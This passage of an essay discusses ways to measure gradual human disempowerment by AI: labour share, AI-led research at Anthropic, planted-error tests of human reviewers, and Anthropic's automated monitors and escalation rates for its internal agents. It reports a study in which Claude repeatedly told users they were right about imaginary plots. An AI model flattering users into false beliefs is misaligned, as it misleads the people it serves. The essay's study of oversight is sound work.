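The labour share is the easiest economic indicator to track because governments already calculate it. Kulveit and colleagues put it at around 60 per cent of US GDP for over a century. A narrower measure from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which covers only non-farm businesses, was 53.8 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since 1947. But much of the decline came in the 2000s, before modern AI, so the record low is not good evidence that AI has begun to displace workers. A continued fall, concentrated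 in the industries that use AI most, would be stronger evidence.

Kulveit and colleagues also want statisticians to measure AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital. This would be difficult because statisticians would have to decide how much of the money spent on AI to count as AI's share. When a law firm replaces a clerk with an AI subscription, for example, the AI company spends some of the fee on its engineers' wages and keeps some as profit. Even a high share wouldn't show who was in charge, since a few human owners might still be making the decisions.

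Another proposed measure, AI's share of major decisions, is closer to what we want to know, but it is hard to tell who made a decision. If an AI recommends closing a factory and a director signs the order, either could be the real decision-maker.

Anthropic has published the most detailed example so far, although it covers only the company's own AI research. Its index uses a six-level scale from the research group Epoch AI, running from no AI involvement to full autonomy. AI "leads" at the second-highest level, meaning that it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude led or collaborated closely with people in more than 90 per cent of the work, but none of it was fully autonomous.

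The exact percentage may be unreliable because Anthropic rated itself, using its own models and internal records such as Slack messages, and has a commercial interest in showing how capable Claude is. Even so, measurement error is unlikely to explain all of such a large rise in six months. The rise shows a rapid change in who does the work, but not whether the supervisors have lost control of it.

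Kulveit and colleagues suggest the complexity of legislation as a political indicator, since people cannot easily challenge laws they do not understand. This is one of their weaker proposals, because tax codes were growing longer well before AI, and a short law can give an automated system wide discretion. AI might also help citizens understand complicated laws. A better test would be whether legislators can explain, without help from AI, what a bill they voted for will do.

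### Testing whether approvers check

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests testing whether human overseers are really in control by planting examples they ought to flag in the work they review and counting how many they miss. Suppose managers at two firms each approve 98 per cent of an AI's recommendations. If the managers at one firm catch nearly every planted error and those at the other catch almost none, only the first group is checking the recommendations.

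The tests have to be large. A reviewer who catches all of 20 planted errors might still be missing up to 14 per cent of such errors, since someone with that miss rate would have about a 5 per cent chance of catching all 20. If she catches all of 200, the limit falls to about 1.5 per cent.

A reviewer can also pass the test without having the power to stop a decision. A comment on the same post points out that planted errors tend to be the kind testers expect, and that organisations may respond slowly to a problem or ignore it for fear of legal liability. Testers should therefore track each planted error beyond the review and record whether anyone stopped the decision.

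Human reviewers are already short of time. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. A company in that position can slow down, review less carefully or let AI do more of the checking. The newsletter The Daily AI Digest reports that in August 2026 Anthropic announced that its coding assistant would stop asking most subscribers for permission before every action, and that an automated classifier would approve most actions instead. Users who had been clicking "yes" without reading lost little from this, but those who had been reading the requests would now have to choose to keep checking.

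Anthropic monitors its own AI agents in a similar way. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 of them worked on its main internal platform at any one time in August. An automated monitor examined every action and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these, or one in 2,000, reached a person. That may be enough if the automated systems pick the right 50, and planted errors would help to show whether they do.

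Repeating the same test every year would be more useful than running it once. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might not notice small losses of control over military AI until they had already given up their authority. It suggests that long-term studies might detect the loss sooner. If reviewers at the same organisation caught 90 per cent of planted errors one year and 60 per cent three years later, on tests of equal difficulty, that would be a clear warning even if a human still signed every decision.

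### Self-reports and the study of Claude conversations

Asking people whether they feel in control is easy, and interviews can help explain figures on AI use. But people who have come to rely on AI may be happy with it, for good or bad reasons. The best evidence on this comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which studied 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

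They looked for conversations that might leave a user with false beliefs, or in which a user handed moral judgements or important personal decisions to the AI. One Claude model filtered out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Another rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each of the three risks. It also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user who regretted sending a message that Claude had written.

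| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe risk of false beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user had adopted false beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had taken actions against their own values | 0.018% |
| Any moderate or severe risk, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| Any moderate or severe risk, in conversations about software | Under 1% |

Severe cases were rare, but at the same rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe risk of false beliefs. In some of the worst cases, Claude repeatedly told users they were right about imaginary plots against them. In others, users sent messages Claude had written to partners or relatives and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

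Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe risks more often than to conversations in general. Users who had adopted false beliefs were also more positive than average, but those who had acted against their values were much less positive. So satisfaction surveys are likely to miss harms that people don't recognise, though they may detect others.

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe risks rose, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10 per cent. Some of the increase may reflect changes in who gave ratings and which conversations they rated. For example, as Claude made fewer basic mistakes, users would have had less reason to rate technical conversations, so a larger proportion of the rated ones would have been personal. But the risks also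 increased within the most personal topics, so a change in subject matter can't explain the whole increase.

The severity ratings are less precise than they look. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but there were only four levels, so someone who rated everything "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The researchers say the study gives a broad picture rather than precise rates. It also covers only one company's product, and because the researchers looked at single conversations, they cannot tell whether a person becomes more dependent over months.

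A bigger problem for judging gradual disempowerment is that the study measures whether people see their situation accurately and act on their own values, not whether they have any influence over society. Someone who correctly understands that her vote no longer matters, and lives by her values anyway, would count as empowered. A society could therefore score perfectly and still be in relative disempowerment.

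Sharma and colleagues suggest how the two might be connected. Before AI replaces people outright, people may have to compete with teams of humans and AI. If those teams do better work but their output reflects their members' values less faithfully, more of what the economy and culture produce could no longer match what anyone wants. The conversations show how this could begin, but the study does not test whether it has begun.

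### Resistance, slow adoption and retained roles

Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes disempowerment worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down. Job losses could lead to strikes, new political movements and stricter laws. People who feel a freedom is under threat often try to get it back, and many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals who may be good at organising. He gives the example of Hollywood's writers, who went on strike in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI.

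He also doubts that disempowerment would be global. The European Union has strong labour protections, the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control over companies, and the United States leaves more to the market, so AI will probably spread at different speeds and in different ways in each. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that countries that limit AI may fall behind those that don't. But if several large economies limited it together, each would face less pressure.

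Jedlička accepts that current protests are too small to stop AI, that a government might crush a revolt and become stronger, and that disempowerment could proceed for a long time before any uprising. He also warns that past societies' escapes from technological traps may give a false sense of security. He identifies ways people could change course but doesn't estimate how likely those ways are to succeed.

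His historical examples also suggest that resistance is most likely to work while AI cannot yet do the job. The Luddites and the Swing rioters resisted fiercely, but he concedes that their direct impact was often short-lived. British workers had more success once they could legally strike against employers who needed them, and Hollywood's writers won because studios still needed scripts. Kulveit and colleagues also think people can still intervene now, so the disagreement is mainly about whether people will act before they lose their bargaining power.

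Narayanan and Kapoor give a different reason for calm in *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that organisations put advances in AI to use much more slowly than those advances are made. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise the work. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a finding that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

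Narayanan and Kapoor expect people's jobs to change rather than vanish. As machines took over physical work, more people had jobs operating and supervising them. Narayanan and Kapoor think a growing share of jobs will likewise consist of telling AI what to do and checking that it does it. People would not have to approve every action, because audits, limits on access and automatic shut-offs can also keep a system under control.

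Anthropic's figures are compatible with this view, because software engineers at an AI company can adopt new AI faster than almost anyone, and a hospital or tax office may take many years longer. Slow adoption would give governments time to respond, but disempowerment could still happen gradually.

The number of supervisors also matters. If one person can oversee AI that does the work of twenty, an employer needs only 5 per cent of its original staff to do the same work. Humans would still control the machines, but unless the amount of work grew or new jobs appeared elsewhere, most people could no longer put pressure on employers by striking. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be right that humans keep control of AI, and Kulveit and colleagues could also be right that most people lose influence.

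### What would favour each side

The observations below would do more to settle the disagreement than heavier AI use, which all sides expect. Economic growth, long lives and regular elections would not settle it, because all are compatible with relative disempowerment. Protests would not settle it either unless they changed something.

| What to observe | Would favour Kulveit and colleagues | Would favour Jedlička or Narayanan and Kapoor |
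|---|---|---|
| Income from work | Falls for years while output grows quickly | Keeps up with output after a period of disruption |
| Displaced workers | Live mainly on government payments | Find new jobs, including well-paid work supervising AI |
| Planted errors | Reviewers catch fewer each year, or cannot stop the decision | Reviewers keep catching them and can act on them |
| Strikes and protests over AI | Stop winning concessions as AI improves | Win lasting rules, even where AI could do the work |
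| Countries that restrict AI | Abandon the rules under competitive pressure | Keep the rules and remain prosperous |
| Unpopular uses of AI | Continue despite votes to end them | End when voters or courts reject them |
| Adoption in hospitals, courts and government | Follows soon after AI becomes capable, with little human checking | Lags by many years, with people keeping important roles |

Some of these measures could conflict. If income from work fell but voters still ended unpopular uses of AI, people would have lost economic power while keeping political power. Kulveit and colleagues would expect political power to weaken later, because economic and political power tend to reinforce each other. If it was still strong after twenty years of low labour income, that would count heavily against their argument.

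Income statistics already exist, and researchers can follow strikes, laws and court cases through public records. Planted-error tests are harder to run because companies and governments have to let outsiders in. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of its own employees. The evaluators could begin with the roughly 50 transcripts that reach a person each week and a sample of those that do not.
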